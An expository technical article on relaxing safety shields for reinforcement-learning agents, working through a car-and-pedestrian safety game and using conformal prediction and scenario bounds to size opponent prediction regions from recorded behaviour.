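# Relaxing safety shields with learned or statistically bounded predictions of other agents

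## What a shield assumes about other agents, and what relaxing it changes

A safety shield is a run-time component that checks a learning agent's actions and allows only those after which the agent can still stay safe. Control engineers call it a safety filter. Shields matter most in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trying actions and collecting rewards. Some of the actions it tries are harmful, and penalizing them makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out. A shield does rule them out, provided its designer supplies a description of the states that count as failures and a model of how the world responds to the agent. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee holds only relative to that model.

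When the world contains pedestrians, drivers or rivals, the model must include a set of actions that each of them might take. They are usually called opponents, a term that covers any agent the designer does not control, whether hostile, indifferent or cooperative. The cautious choice is to include every physically possible action. In a two-drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, the shield treats the second drone as if it were trying to crash into the first, so the guarantee holds however the second one flies. On a road, the same caution can bring the agent to a halt. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) simulated a car meeting a person who crosses its road. A driving policy that guarded against every possible action of that person failed to finish within 10 seconds in most trials.

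Designers therefore relax the shield by replacing the worst-case set of opponent actions with a smaller set that data support. This makes the shield more permissive, meaning it allows more actions or more states. What they give up depends on how the shield turns assumptions about opponents into a list of allowed actions.

### The safety game

The standard construction treats safety as a game between two players. The agent picks an action, the opponent replies, and the agent loses if the game ever reaches a failure state such as a collision. Könighofer and colleagues solve this game on a finite graph by working backwards from the set of unsafe states. Their algorithm repeatedly adds every state from which the opponent can answer any action with a move into the set, and it stops when there are no more states to add. This takes time linear in the size of the graph. In their running example,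 a drone flies between buildings in a wind that can push it off course. One cell next to a building is dangerous because the wind can push the drone into the unsafe set whether it flies north or east. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can stay safe against every behaviour in the model.

Cars and pedestrians have positions and speeds instead of cells, and for them a graded version does the same work. Up to notation, Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, writes it as

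$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\, g(x),\ \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}}\ \min_{o \in \mathcal{O}(x)} V\big(f(x,u,o)\big) \Big\}$$

The state $x$ holds the positions and speeds of both parties. The margin $g(x)$ measures how far $x$ is from failure, for instance the gap between car and pedestrian, and is negative exactly in the failure states. The agent picks $u$ from its own actions $\mathcal{U}$, the opponent picks $o$ from the opponent action set $\mathcal{O}(x)$, and $f(x,u,o)$ is the state one time step later. The minimum sits inside the maximum, so the opponent chooses after seeing the agent's action, which is a further cautious assumption. Control engineers know the recursion as the discrete-time Isaacs equation.

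The value $V(x)$ is the largest margin that the agent can guarantee never to fall below, now or at any later time, against an opponent who does the worst that $\mathcal{O}$ permits. To compute it, start with $V = g$ and apply the right-hand side over and over; $k$ sweeps look $k$ steps ahead. (Starting from $g$ matters. Any constant below the lowest possible margin also solves the equation, and sweeping down from $g$ finds the largest solution, which is the right one.)

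The winning region is then the set of states with $V(x) \ge 0$, and the allowed actions in a state are

$$A(x) = \Big\{\, u \in \mathcal{U} :\ \min_{o \in \mathcal{O}(x)} V\big(f(x,u,o)\big) \ge 0 \Big\}$$

Both properties follow from the recursion. If $V(x) \ge 0$, neither term inside the outer minimum is negative, so the present state is not a failure and at least one action leads to a state with $V \ge 0$ however the opponent responds. That next state is also in the winning region, so the same reasoning applies there. An agent that starts in the winning region and takes only allowed actions therefore never fails and never runs out of allowed actions. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses this test, allowing an action if the worst-case value of the next state is nonnegative.

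An action that fails the check triggers the fallback. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026), the fallback is the action with the highest worst-case value. Könighofer and colleagues mention simpler choices, such as braking or landing, for an agent that has ended up outside the winning region. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a software tool that offers the least risky actions in such a state. The shield still acts outside the winning region, but the argument above no longer applies there.

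### A car and a pedestrian

In this example, a 4 m long car drives at 8 m/s along a straight road and can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs 2 s and 8 m to stop. Every half second it either keeps its speed or brakes. A pedestrian stands ahead, 2.5 m outside the strip of road the car will pass through, and can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction. Failure means contact while the car is moving, because the car can't prevent her from walking into it once it has stopped.

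After 2 s she may be anywhere in a disc with a radius of 4 m. Now suppose that recordings of people at this kerb support a much smaller disc, with a radius of 0.9 m around the place where she stands. Its area is about a twentieth of the other's. The simplest way to put this into the game is to cap her speed at 0.45 m/s, which gives 0.9 m in 2 s. The two caps lead to these allowed actions:

| Distance from the car to the pedestrian's level | Cap of 2 m/s (worst case) | Cap of 0.45 m/s (relaxed) |
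|---|---|---|
| 24 m | keep speed, brake | keep speed, brake |
| 12 m | brake | keep speed, brake |
| 9 m | none (outside the winning region) | keep speed, brake |

At 24 m the car can keep its speed for another half second and still stop 12 m short of her, so the relaxation changes nothing. At 12 m, braking at once stops the car 4 m short of her level, at a point she cannot reach within the 2 s. Keeping speed for another half second would move the stopping point to 12 m, and she can be in the strip 11 m along after about 1.35 s, before the car can pass and too close for it to stop. The worst-case shield therefore makes the car brake. At 9 m, neither option is safe in the worst case. If the car brakes, she can reach the last stretch before its 8 m stopping point while it is still moving through it. If it keeps its speed, its rear clears her level after 1.6 s, but she can reach the strip in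 1.25 s. Under the cap of 0.45 m/s, she needs more than 5 s to reach the strip, and the car has passed well before then.

### What a smaller opponent action set changes

The pattern in the table is general. Let $\mathcal{O}'(x)$ be contained in $\mathcal{O}(x)$ for every state $x$, and compute $V'$ and $V$ from the same starting point $g$. Suppose that $V' \ge V$ everywhere after $k$ sweeps. In the next sweep, the opponent in the relaxed game minimises over a subset of the original replies, so its best reply hurts the agent no more than before. The outer steps (the maximum over the agent's actions, then the minimum with $g$) preserve the order. Hence $V' \ge V$ everywhere after every sweep, so the new winning region contains the old one and every action that was allowed stays allowed. The gain can be zero, as at 24 m, if the replies that the designer removed were never the ones that hurt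 the agent.

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, prove a stronger continuous-time counterpart. If an agent can stay inside a region despite any disturbance in a larger set, it can also do so for a smaller set. The smaller set needs to lie inside the larger one only on the region's boundary, because a continuous path cannot leave the region without crossing it. A wrong bound therefore does not compromise safety everywhere. For example, a pedestrian who sprints when the car is 60 m away violates the relaxed bound, but safety is unaffected because the car is still far from the boundary.

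Near the boundary, relaxing the shield can lead to a collision. Suppose the car is at 12 m and the pedestrian walks straight into the road at 2 m/s, while the relaxed shield assumes she walks no faster than 0.45 m/s. The shield lets the car keep its speed. Half a second later she is 1.5 m from the strip, which would take her 3.3 s at the assumed speed, so the shield allows the same action again. After a full second she is 0.5 m away. The car needs 1 s to clear her and the shield calculates that she needs 1.1 s to reach the strip, so it allows the action a third time. The car hits her at 8 m/s. The shield calculated correctly each time, but for a game that wrongly limited her speed. It will keep solving the wrong game unless something in the system detects her actual speed and enlarges the assumed set.

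In simulations by Hu and colleagues, relaxing a car's shield saved time but led to failures when the other agent broke the shield's assumptions. The opponent was either a pedestrian or a Segway rider, and the relaxed shield ignored either type while its estimated probability was below 20%. In 1,000 random encounters where the opponent took only actions that the shield had allowed for, the relaxed policy had no failures and took 4.73 s on average, compared with 6.27 s for a worst-case policy that always guarded against both types. When the opponent could also take actions belonging to types with an estimated probability as low as 5%, the relaxed policy failed in 3.3% of encounters, while the worst-case policy still had no failures.

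Those runs used a model with five state variables, small enough to solve the game to high accuracy on a grid. With eighteen variables, Hu and colleagues had to approximate the value function with neural networks, so neither policy kept its guarantee. Against a trained adversary confined to the relaxed set, the worst-case policy failed in 22.3% of trials and the relaxed policy in 5.7%. When the adversary was not confined to that set, the relaxed policy failed in 36.4% of trials and the worst-case policy in 8.1%. So a worst-case assumption does not by itself make a shield safe when the solution is approximate, but the relaxed policy still failed much more often when its assumption was violated.

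Hu's later verification runs on the same crossing show the link more directly. The opponent stepped outside the assumed set in 475 of 20,000 simulated encounters, and 338 of those 475 (about 71%) ended in failure. Of the other 19,525 encounters, 100 (about 0.5%) ended in failure. Harder starting positions may account for some of this gap, but their effect would have to be large to explain a factor of 140.

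### Restricting actions or fixing regions

So far, the relaxation has kept the game but restricted the opponent's possible actions. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a shield that still guards against the worst remaining action, but excludes those that are very improbable under a model of human driving. The paper acknowledges that any such model might be wrong, so the shield gradually returns to the full set when a driver stops fitting the model. In *Deception Game*, the set also depends on the shield's current belief about the opponent.

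Other designers drop the game. They fix, for each future time $t$, a region $R_t$ that should contain the opponent, and look for a path that stays clear of all of them. The region may be the worst-case disc, or it may be a prediction region, a set around a forecast position that contains the opponent with a stated probability (conformal prediction is the usual way of setting its size). Write $c$ for the car's own state, $m(c, R_t)$ for its distance from the region, and $f_c$ for the car's own motion. The recursion becomes

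$$V_t(c) = \min\Big\{\, m(c, R_t),\ \max_{u \in \mathcal{U}} V_{t+1}\big(f_c(c,u)\big) \Big\}$$

up to some final time. The inner minimum has gone, and with it the opponent's state. This is a much smaller problem, and it accepts regions from any forecasting method, which goes a long way to explain its appeal.

Planning around fixed regions also removes the car's ability to respond. *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a plan doesn't account for the car later seeing where the human went, whereas in the game the car can swerve if the other driver swerves. Suppose our car is 30 m from the pedestrian and plans with worst-case discs. It would draw level with her after 3.75 s, when the disc has a radius of 7.5 m and covers the road, so no path past her exists.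 In the game, the car can keep its speed for now because it can look again in half a second and still stop. Planners recover part of this ability by using short horizons, replanning often and accepting plans that end in a stop, but they cannot recover cases where the right response depends on which way the opponent turns. With matching assumptions, the game never allows less than fixed regions do, because a path that avoids every place the opponent could reach also wins the game.

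*Deception Game* and Tian and colleagues both make this criticism of fixed regions. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) does too, but notes an exception. If a car loses its sensors after making a plan, it can use only what it last saw, so only a path around all the regions is safe. The paper also points out that shrinking the regions by assuming that others obey traffic law removes the guarantee of avoiding collisions and leaves only a guarantee of not being at fault in them.

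The two forms also fail under different behaviour. A pedestrian who takes one quick stride and then stops violates the 0.45 m/s cap but may well be inside the 0.9 m disc after 2 s.

A more serious difference arises when her movement depends on how the car drives. A fixed region treats her path as independent of the car's. With the worst-case disc, this only makes the shield more restrictive than necessary, since the disc contains every place she could reach however the car drives. A region fitted to data may miss places she could go, because the people in the recordings were reacting to the traffic in front of them. If the 0.9 m came from people watching cars slow down, it may not describe people watching a car that keeps its speed, which the relaxed shield now permits. Hu's verification method explicitly assumes that the other agent's behavior is independent of the shield's choices, and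 he warns that this assumption may fail when those choices substantially influence the opponent.

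## Setting the size of a prediction region from recorded behaviour

Designers usually get a radius like that of the 0.9 m disc around the pedestrian at the kerb from split conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to set the size of a region around its next forecast. The method works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can analyse, and assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) credits it to Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002) and Vovk and colleagues (2005).

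### From recorded walks to a radius

The designer first divides the recordings in two. One part trains the predictor. The other part, $N$ walks that played no role in training, is the calibration data. Four steps follow:

1. Run the predictor on the beginning of each calibration walk and note its forecast.
2. Give each walk a nonconformity score, a number that says how wrong the forecast was. Here it is the distance between the forecast position and the pedestrian's true position after 2 s.
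3. Sort the $N$ scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score of rank $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the radius. Here $\alpha$ is the share of misses that the designer accepts, and the brackets mean rounding up.

At run time, the prediction region is a disc of that radius around the new forecast. Its coverage, the probability that it contains the pedestrian, is at least $1-\alpha$. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the same procedure for any score, so the region need not be a disc.

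Suppose the designer has 99 calibration walks from the kerb, a predictor that always predicts the pedestrian will stay where she is, and $\alpha = 0.05$. The rank is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$. If the 95th smallest score is 0.9 m, the radius is 0.9 m, and at most four of the 99 people moved further than that.

The proof takes only a few lines. Call the calibration scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$ and the score of the next walk, which nobody knows yet, $S_{N+1}$. Assume that the $N+1$ walks are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. (Independent draws from one population satisfy this.) Training is over before calibration starts, so the predictor treats all $N+1$ walks alike and their scores are exchangeable too. Now sort all $N+1$ scores, breaking ties at random. The new score is equally likely to land in any position, so it is among the $k$ smallest with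 probability $k/(N+1)$. When it is, at most $k-1$ calibration scores come before it, and so it cannot exceed $S_{(k)}$, the $k$-th smallest of them. Therefore

$$P\big(S_{N+1} \le S_{(k)}\big) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{N+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

Without ties the first inequality is an equality, and the 99 walks give a coverage of exactly 95%.

The coverage is valid even when the forecasts are poor, because a predictor with large errors gets a large radius. The calibration walks must be separate from the training walks, however. A predictor usually fits the walks it was trained on better than new ones, so a radius based on its errors on the training walks would be too small. Full conformal prediction, an older and more general version, avoids dividing the data, but it has to retrain the predictor for every outcome that might occur, which is rarely practical with a neural network.

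### How many recordings a coverage level needs

The rank $k$ cannot be larger than $N$, because there are only $N$ scores. This requires $N + 1 \ge 1/\alpha$, so a coverage of 95% needs at least 19 calibration walks, and 99.9% needs at least 999. With 18 walks, the rank for 95% would be 19. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the radius to infinity in such a case. The designer of a shield can cut the prediction region down to the worst-case disc without losing coverage, because the pedestrian can't leave that disc, but the shield is then not relaxed.

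With the minimum number of walks, the radius is the largest recorded error, so a single unusual walk can determine it. If one of 999 people at the kerb sprinted and covered the full 4 m, the 99.9% region is the worst-case disc again. More recordings help if sprints are rarer than one in a thousand, because the radius is then no longer the largest error. If sprints are more common than that, more data won't help, because a region that contains 99.9% of pedestrians has to contain some of the sprinters. How far a designer can relax a shield at a given level therefore depends on how often people do unusual things and on the number of recordings.

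### Average coverage and the calibration set in hand

The probability in the proof is taken over the random draw of both the calibration walks and the new walk. It is the success rate of a designer who records 99 fresh walks before every encounter. Real designers record one set and use its radius for all later encounters, as Binny and Dixit point out. They care about the coverage given the set they have, which varies from set to set.

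It is possible to calculate how much it varies. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a new walk has a score of at most $r$. The coverage given the calibration set is then $F(S_{(k)})$. If the walks are independent and the scores have no ties, the numbers $F(S_1), \dots, F(S_N)$ are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The $k$-th smallest of $N$ such numbers follows a Beta distribution:

$$F\big(S_{(k)}\big) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; N+1-k)$$

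For $N = 99$ and $k = 95$, the coverage follows a Beta(95, 5) distribution. Its mean is 0.95, but its fifth percentile is about 0.910. One designer in twenty therefore gets a region that misses 9% of pedestrians or more, and can't tell this from the calibration data. The formula also requires the walks to be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that exchangeability, which was enough for the average coverage, is not enough here.

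A designer who wants protection against an unlucky calibration set can take a higher rank. With 99 walks, the 98th score instead of the 95th gives a coverage of at least 95% for about 96% of calibration sets. The disc grows accordingly, since its radius is now the second-largest error. The minimum number of walks also goes up:

| Coverage | Walks needed for the average guarantee | Walks needed for the guarantee to hold in 95% of calibration sets |
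|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 2,995 |

Some papers replace the Beta calculation with a simpler bound that needs more data. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) lowers $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2N}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of an unlucky calibration set. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the lowered $\alpha$ is negative for any $N$ below 600, so the formula requires at least 600 recorded walks, compared with 59 for the exact Beta calculation.

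### Coverage for children, or at night

A prediction region can reach its target coverage on average and still miss far more often in some kinds of encounter than in others. Suppose one pedestrian in ten is a child, and the region contains 98% of adults but only 68% of children. The average coverage is $0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 68\% = 95\%$, so a 95% guarantee holds, yet the region misses almost a third of the children. Coverage can also be below average at night, in rain or near a bus stop.

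This problem is especially serious for shields, because a wrong bound causes harm near the edge of the winning region. If close encounters near that edge make up 5% of the calibration data, a prediction region could miss in every one of them and still have 95% coverage on average. The designer could calibrate on close encounters alone, but these probably have the fewest recordings.

When the number of groups is limited, the designer can sort the calibration walks into groups and compute a radius for each, and the car looks up the right one at run time. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that each group then has its own coverage guarantee, provided the designer chose the groups without looking at the calibration data. The sample-size rule applies to each group separately. Three age bands, day and night, and dry and wet roads make twelve groups, which need at least 228 walks for 95% coverage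 and 11,988 for 99.9%, and more if the walks are not evenly divided among the groups. The car must also identify the right group, so a separate radius for children is of little use if the car misclassifies a child as an adult.

In *Learning-Based Conformal Tube MPC for Safe Control in Interactive Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Gao and Yin (2025) apply this idea to positions. They divide the joint state space of a car and a pedestrian into cells and calibrate a separate error bound for each. This allows for a predictor that is accurate at long range but poor at close range. They concede that the data within a cell may come from a mixture of behaviours and are then not strictly exchangeable, so they claim only approximate coverage.

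Finer and finer groups do not lead to coverage in every exact situation. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews results that rule out such coverage for any method, conformal or not, that makes no assumptions about the distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues argue this by comparing our world with one that differs only in a single exact situation, such as a pedestrian at a certain position walking at 1.31725 m/s. In the second world, that situation comes up once in a billion encounters and always ends in the same outcome, which can be anything. Recordings from the two worlds would almost certainly look the same, so a method would produce the same region in both. But in the second world, the region has to contain the chosen outcome with probability $1-\alpha$. Since the situation and the outcome were arbitrary, the region has to be uselessly large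 everywhere. For a one-dimensional forecast, it must have infinite length with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

So coverage given the calibration set is attainable, but coverage given the exact situation is not, as *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) also notes. Designers can still try to reduce the unevenness across situations, often by dividing each error by the predictor's own estimate of its uncertainty before sorting the scores. The region then grows for a pedestrian whose next move is hard to guess and shrinks for one who is standing still and talking on the phone. This tends to even out coverage if the uncertainty estimates are informative, but it does not strengthen the guarantee. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore argues for measuring how far a given method is from coverage in each situation.

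### Covering a whole path

A shield must account for where the pedestrian may be at every moment until the car has stopped or passed, not only 2 s ahead. A forecast every 0.1 s gives 20 regions over those 2 s. If each region had 95% coverage and misses at different steps were independent, the pedestrian would leave at least one region in 64% of walks.

The simplest correction is a union bound. The probability that at least one of 20 forecasts fails is at most the sum of their individual failure probabilities, so a 5% limit on the total allows each step's forecast a 0.25% chance of failure. By the sample-size rule, this requires at least 399 calibration walks, compared with 19 for a single forecast at 5%.

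*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound and is an early and influential application of conformal prediction to motion planning. Earlier planners either had no guarantee or relied on strong assumptions, such as Gaussian errors. Lindemann and colleagues knew of no earlier valid safety guarantee for planning among moving agents without such assumptions. They did assume that the trajectories are independent and that the robot's behaviour does not change how the pedestrians move.

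In the first experiment, a neural network forecast three simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, with 2,000 trajectories for calibration and an allowed miss rate of 5% over all the steps. The rule then sets each step's region by the 1,996th smallest of the 2,000 errors at that step. Of 500 test trajectories, 498 (99.6%) stayed inside all their regions, though only 95% had to. The union bound is probably the reason. A pedestrian who has strayed from the forecast at step 10 has usually strayed at step 11 as well, and the bound counts this as two separate misses. If the same trajectories missed at every step, the true miss rate would be 0.25% instead of 5%, which is close to the 0.4% in the test. The regions were therefore larger than necessary, and a shield built on them would have blocked actions unnecessarily.

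In their second experiment, Lindemann and colleagues simulated a car at a crossing with four pedestrians for 30 s, or 60 steps. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, a union bound over all 60 steps would have required using the largest of the 1,500 errors as the radius. They divided the permitted 5% among 30 steps instead, so the guarantee covers half the drive. In 100 runs on held-out trajectories, the car came closer than the required distance once. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4.7% (at 95% confidence), just under the permitted 5%. The planner also departed from the theorem in two ways, so the result is evidence about the system they built more than about the theorem. For each look-ahead time, the planner used the smallest of the radii computed at different moments, and it could soften the distance constraint.

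Giving each walk a single score avoids the division by 20. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the largest distance between the forecast and true positions at any step. The ordinary rank rule then gives one radius, and with probability 95% the pedestrian stays within that radius of the forecast at every step. This again requires at least nineteen walks. Because each score covers a whole walk, the method accounts for misses that occur together.

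The disadvantage is that every step gets the same radius. Errors grow with time, so the radius mostly reflects the last few steps and is far too large for the first few, which matter most to a car that is about to act. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) solves this by weighting the errors at different steps before taking the largest. Suppose typical errors after 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 s are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 m. Each walk's score is its largest ratio of error to typical error. If the rank rule returns 1.1, the radii are 0.11, 0.33, 0.66 and 0.99 m, whereas the unweighted score might give about 0.9 m throughout. The method uses two calibration sets, one to choose the weights and one to set the radii, because weights tuned to the same walks that set the radii would make those walks' scores misleadingly low compared with a new walk's.

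### Many forecasts from one walk

The sample size in the rule is the number of walks, not the number of forecasts. Forecasts from one walk involve the same person, walking at the same pace to the same destination, so their errors tend to be large or small together. Twenty walks of 10 s each, with a forecast every 0.1 s, give 2,000 scores, which would be enough for a coverage of 99.9% if the scores were independent, but the sample size is still 20.

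In the extreme case, all 100 errors in a walk are equal, so the 2,000 scores contain only 20 different values. The 99.9% threshold is the 1,999th smallest score, which is the largest of the 20. The next walk exceeds it with probability 1/21, so the region misses in about 4.8% of encounters rather than the 0.1% the designer expects. Real data lie somewhere between this case and full independence, and it is hard to know where.

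The safe approach is to take one score from each walk. This can be the largest error along the walk, which gives a guarantee for the whole walk, or the error at one randomly chosen moment, which gives a guarantee for a random moment of a new walk. The data should also be split by walk. If a designer randomly divides individual moments between training and calibration, neighbouring moments from one walk end up in both sets, and the calibration errors come out too small. Wang and colleagues face this risk because they treat individual time steps from recorded trajectories as independent observations and split them at random.

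*Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) derives coverage bounds for split conformal prediction that apply to dependent data, replacing exchangeability with other assumptions. A designer who relies on these bounds has to argue that the recordings meet those assumptions. If each walk instead gives one score, only the walks need to be exchangeable. That condition can still fail, for instance if all the recordings come from one crossing on one afternoon and the car drives elsewhere.

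### Several opponents at once

If each of three pedestrians has a 95% prediction region, the chance that all three stay inside their regions can be below 95%. The ways to correct for this are much the same as for the steps of a path. For example, a union bound divides the allowed 5% chance of error by three, so each pedestrian may have at most a 1.67% chance of leaving their region.

Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, use a different formula. If agents act independently of each other given everything that has happened so far, a total miss rate of $\gamma$ for $n$ agents allows each of them a rate of

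$$\alpha = 1 - (1-\gamma)^{1/n}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.05$ and three agents, assuming independence raises the allowed error per agent from the union bound's 1.67% to 1.70%. In split conformal prediction, this would lower the minimum number of recordings from 59 to 58. That assumption fails if the agents' next moves depend on something they all see but the shield does not, such as a friend waving from across the street. The union bound seems clearly preferable here, since it holds however the agents depend on each other.

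The third option also takes the largest error, but over all the agents in a scene. Lindemann and colleagues did this in both experiments, and Binny and Dixit take the largest error over agents and over time. Each recorded scene then provides one score that reflects the agents' joint behaviour, so people who move together cause no difficulty. But the largest of eight errors is usually greater than the largest of three, so a radius from scenes with three pedestrians will be too small for a crowd. Lindemann and colleagues left an arbitrary number of agents to future work, and Muthali and colleagues consider only the three agents nearest to the car. Calibrating on a mix of scenes with different numbers of agents restores the average guarantee if the car later meets the same mix, but the region will probably miss more often in crowds.

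### Regions that respect how vehicles move

A disc around a forecast position allows for the same error in every direction. That suits a person standing at a kerb, but not a moving car, which cannot slide sideways. Muthali and colleagues therefore bound a vehicle's acceleration and rate of turning, and work out where it could go within those bounds.

The method starts from a neural network that predicts the actions of nearby vehicles and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A regression model uses this uncertainty to set lower and upper limits on the prediction error. A calibration step then widens or narrows the limits as errors come in during the drive, which controls how often errors fall outside them in the long run. Split conformal prediction would not suit this step because it assumes exchangeable data, and successive moments of one drive are not exchangeable. Finally, a reachability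 calculation finds all the positions that a vehicle can reach with actions inside the limits, and these positions form the prediction region.

They tested the method on 100 scenes from nuScenes, a collection of real driving recordings. They used the first 13 s of each scene for calibration and the last 5.5 s for testing, with a target of 95% coverage for the three nearest agents together. They compared the method with two earlier ones. Nakamura and Bansal also compute reachable positions, but take their limits from the network's own probability distribution over actions. Luo and colleagues use split conformal prediction to warn drivers of danger, and their warnings were converted into regions for the comparison. The table gives coverage and average area.

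| Method | 0.5 s ahead | 1.5 s ahead | 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muthali and colleagues | 96.4%, 39 m² | 96.8%, 462 m² | 98.5%, 3,713 m² |
| Nakamura and Bansal | 92.6%, 57 m² | 81.6%, 886 m² | 90.2%, 4,285 m² |
| Luo and colleagues | 100%, 425 m² | 100%, 683 m² | 96.8%, 1,814 m² |

Nakamura and Bansal's method produced larger regions and still fell short of 95% coverage, which is a good argument for calibrating a network's uncertainty instead of trusting it. The comparison with Luo and colleagues is less one-sided, since their regions are eleven times as large at half a second but only half as large at 3 s, with sufficient coverage at both. The reachable positions spread quickly because small differences in acceleration and steering add up. An area of 3,713 m² is equivalent to a disc with a radius of 34 m, and a shield that had to avoid all of it would be about as restrictive as a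 worst-case one. The percentages also apply to each look-ahead time separately, so they are weaker than a guarantee for the whole path.

The early regions matter most for a planner that replans every half second. In 200 scenes from another set of recordings, the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a simulated car had 3 s to reach the point that the human driver had reached. It covered an average of 54% of the distance with the regions of Muthali and colleagues, 49% with those of Nakamura and Bansal, and 31% with those of Luo and colleagues. The only collision occurred with the regions of Luo and colleagues, when a very large region forced the car into a sharp evasive turn. One collision is too few to rank the methods by safety, but it shows that a larger region is not always safer. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the test can't show how they would have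 reacted to it.

### What later work has changed

Later papers have largely kept the step that sorts the errors and picks one, but have changed the type of error used and the resulting guarantee. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use one score for the whole path, where Lindemann and colleagues needed a union bound. Their paper and Binny and Dixit's both state guarantees for the calibration set actually used, instead of the average over all sets.

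The resulting guarantee does not always cover all the predictions the planner uses. Binny and Dixit compute one radius for each look-ahead time, such as one step or ten steps ahead. Each radius holds throughout the interaction with the stated probability, but only for its own look-ahead time. If ten radii each hold with 95% probability, the guaranteed probability that all ten hold together is only 50%. Lindemann and colleagues prove that the one-step region is enough for the safety guarantee if the planner finds a valid plan at every step, because it carries out only the first step of each plan before making a new one. Longer forecasts then help the planner avoid dead ends.

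Other work updates the radius during operation. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024), for example, builds a shield from regions updated this way. The most recent papers drop the assumption that pedestrians behave the same way however the car drives. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues enlarge the radius before each change of policy to allow for pedestrians' reactions, and Binny and Dixit recalibrate on new interactions recorded after each change. Both methods need new recordings for each new policy, so the minimum numbers of walks apply again whenever the designer changes the policy.

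## Fitting the set of actions an opponent may take

A prediction region describes where a pedestrian may be, but the safety game requires a set $\mathcal{O}(x)$ of actions that she may take at each step. The 0.9 m disc at the kerb doesn't justify a speed cap of 0.45 m/s, since a person can exceed that speed for one quick stride and still end up inside the disc. To keep the game, and with it the car's ability to respond to new observations, a designer has to fit $\mathcal{O}(x)$ to recorded behaviour at each step.

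### Bounds from recorded driving

In *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets*, Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues (2017) look for the smallest set that contains a chosen share of the recordings. They bound whole trajectories, though the same procedure works for actions. For trajectories that start at a common point, the set is a band between a lower and an upper curve. An optimisation program makes the band as narrow as possible by choosing which recordings to leave out as outliers. With 100 trajectories and four outliers, the program took 0.04 s, while trying every combination took 311 s.

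The test of the method used 1,000 lane changes by ten people on a simulated two-lane road, with separate bands for lane keeping and lane changing. The table shows how many validation trajectories stayed inside each band and how much smaller that band was than a generic reachable set for a car at that speed.

| Share of recordings the band had to contain | Lane keeping: inside, area saved | Lane changing: inside, area saved |
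|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98%, 64% | 84%, 11% |
| 90% | 72%, 72% | 68%, 43% |
| 80% | 63%, 79% | 66%, 51% |

A band fitted to 90% of the recordings missed about three in ten new trajectories. One likely reason is that the program drops whichever recordings widen the band most, so the 90% coverage doesn't carry over to new drivers. Errors in recognising whether a driver is about to change lanes may add to the shortfall. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues also found that their program discards extreme steering first and favours trajectories that slow down. This makes the band poorly suited to a shield, which most needs to guard against sudden swerves.

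### How many samples a bound needs

The scenario approach, a method from control theory for optimising against sampled constraints, bounds the probability that a new sample falls outside the fitted set. For $N$ samples of the pedestrian's velocity along and across the road, the fitted set is the smallest box that contains them all. The box has four limits, the lowest and highest values in each direction, so at most four samples are needed to determine it. If these samples and a new one are all drawn independently from one population, each of the $N+1$ is equally likely to be among the four or fewer that determine the box around all of them. The new sample lies outside the original box only if it is one of these, so the probability that it does is at most $4/(N+1)$.

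This is an average over calibration sets. For the set in hand, let $\alpha$ again be the accepted miss rate, $\delta$ the accepted chance of an unlucky set, and $d$ the number of fitted limits. A sufficient number of samples is

$$N \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\Big).$$

For the box, $d = 4$. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the right-hand side is $40 \times (6.91 + 4) = 436.3$, so the designer needs 437 samples. The formula is a convenient simplification of a sharper condition,

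$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{N-i} \;\le\; \delta ,$$

which 257 samples already satisfy. With a single limit and $\delta = 0.05$ the sharper condition gives 59, the same number as conformal prediction needs for 95% coverage in 95% of calibration sets. That is no coincidence. Hu mentions a result by Lin and Bansal that their conformal test of a learned shield reduces to a scenario problem.

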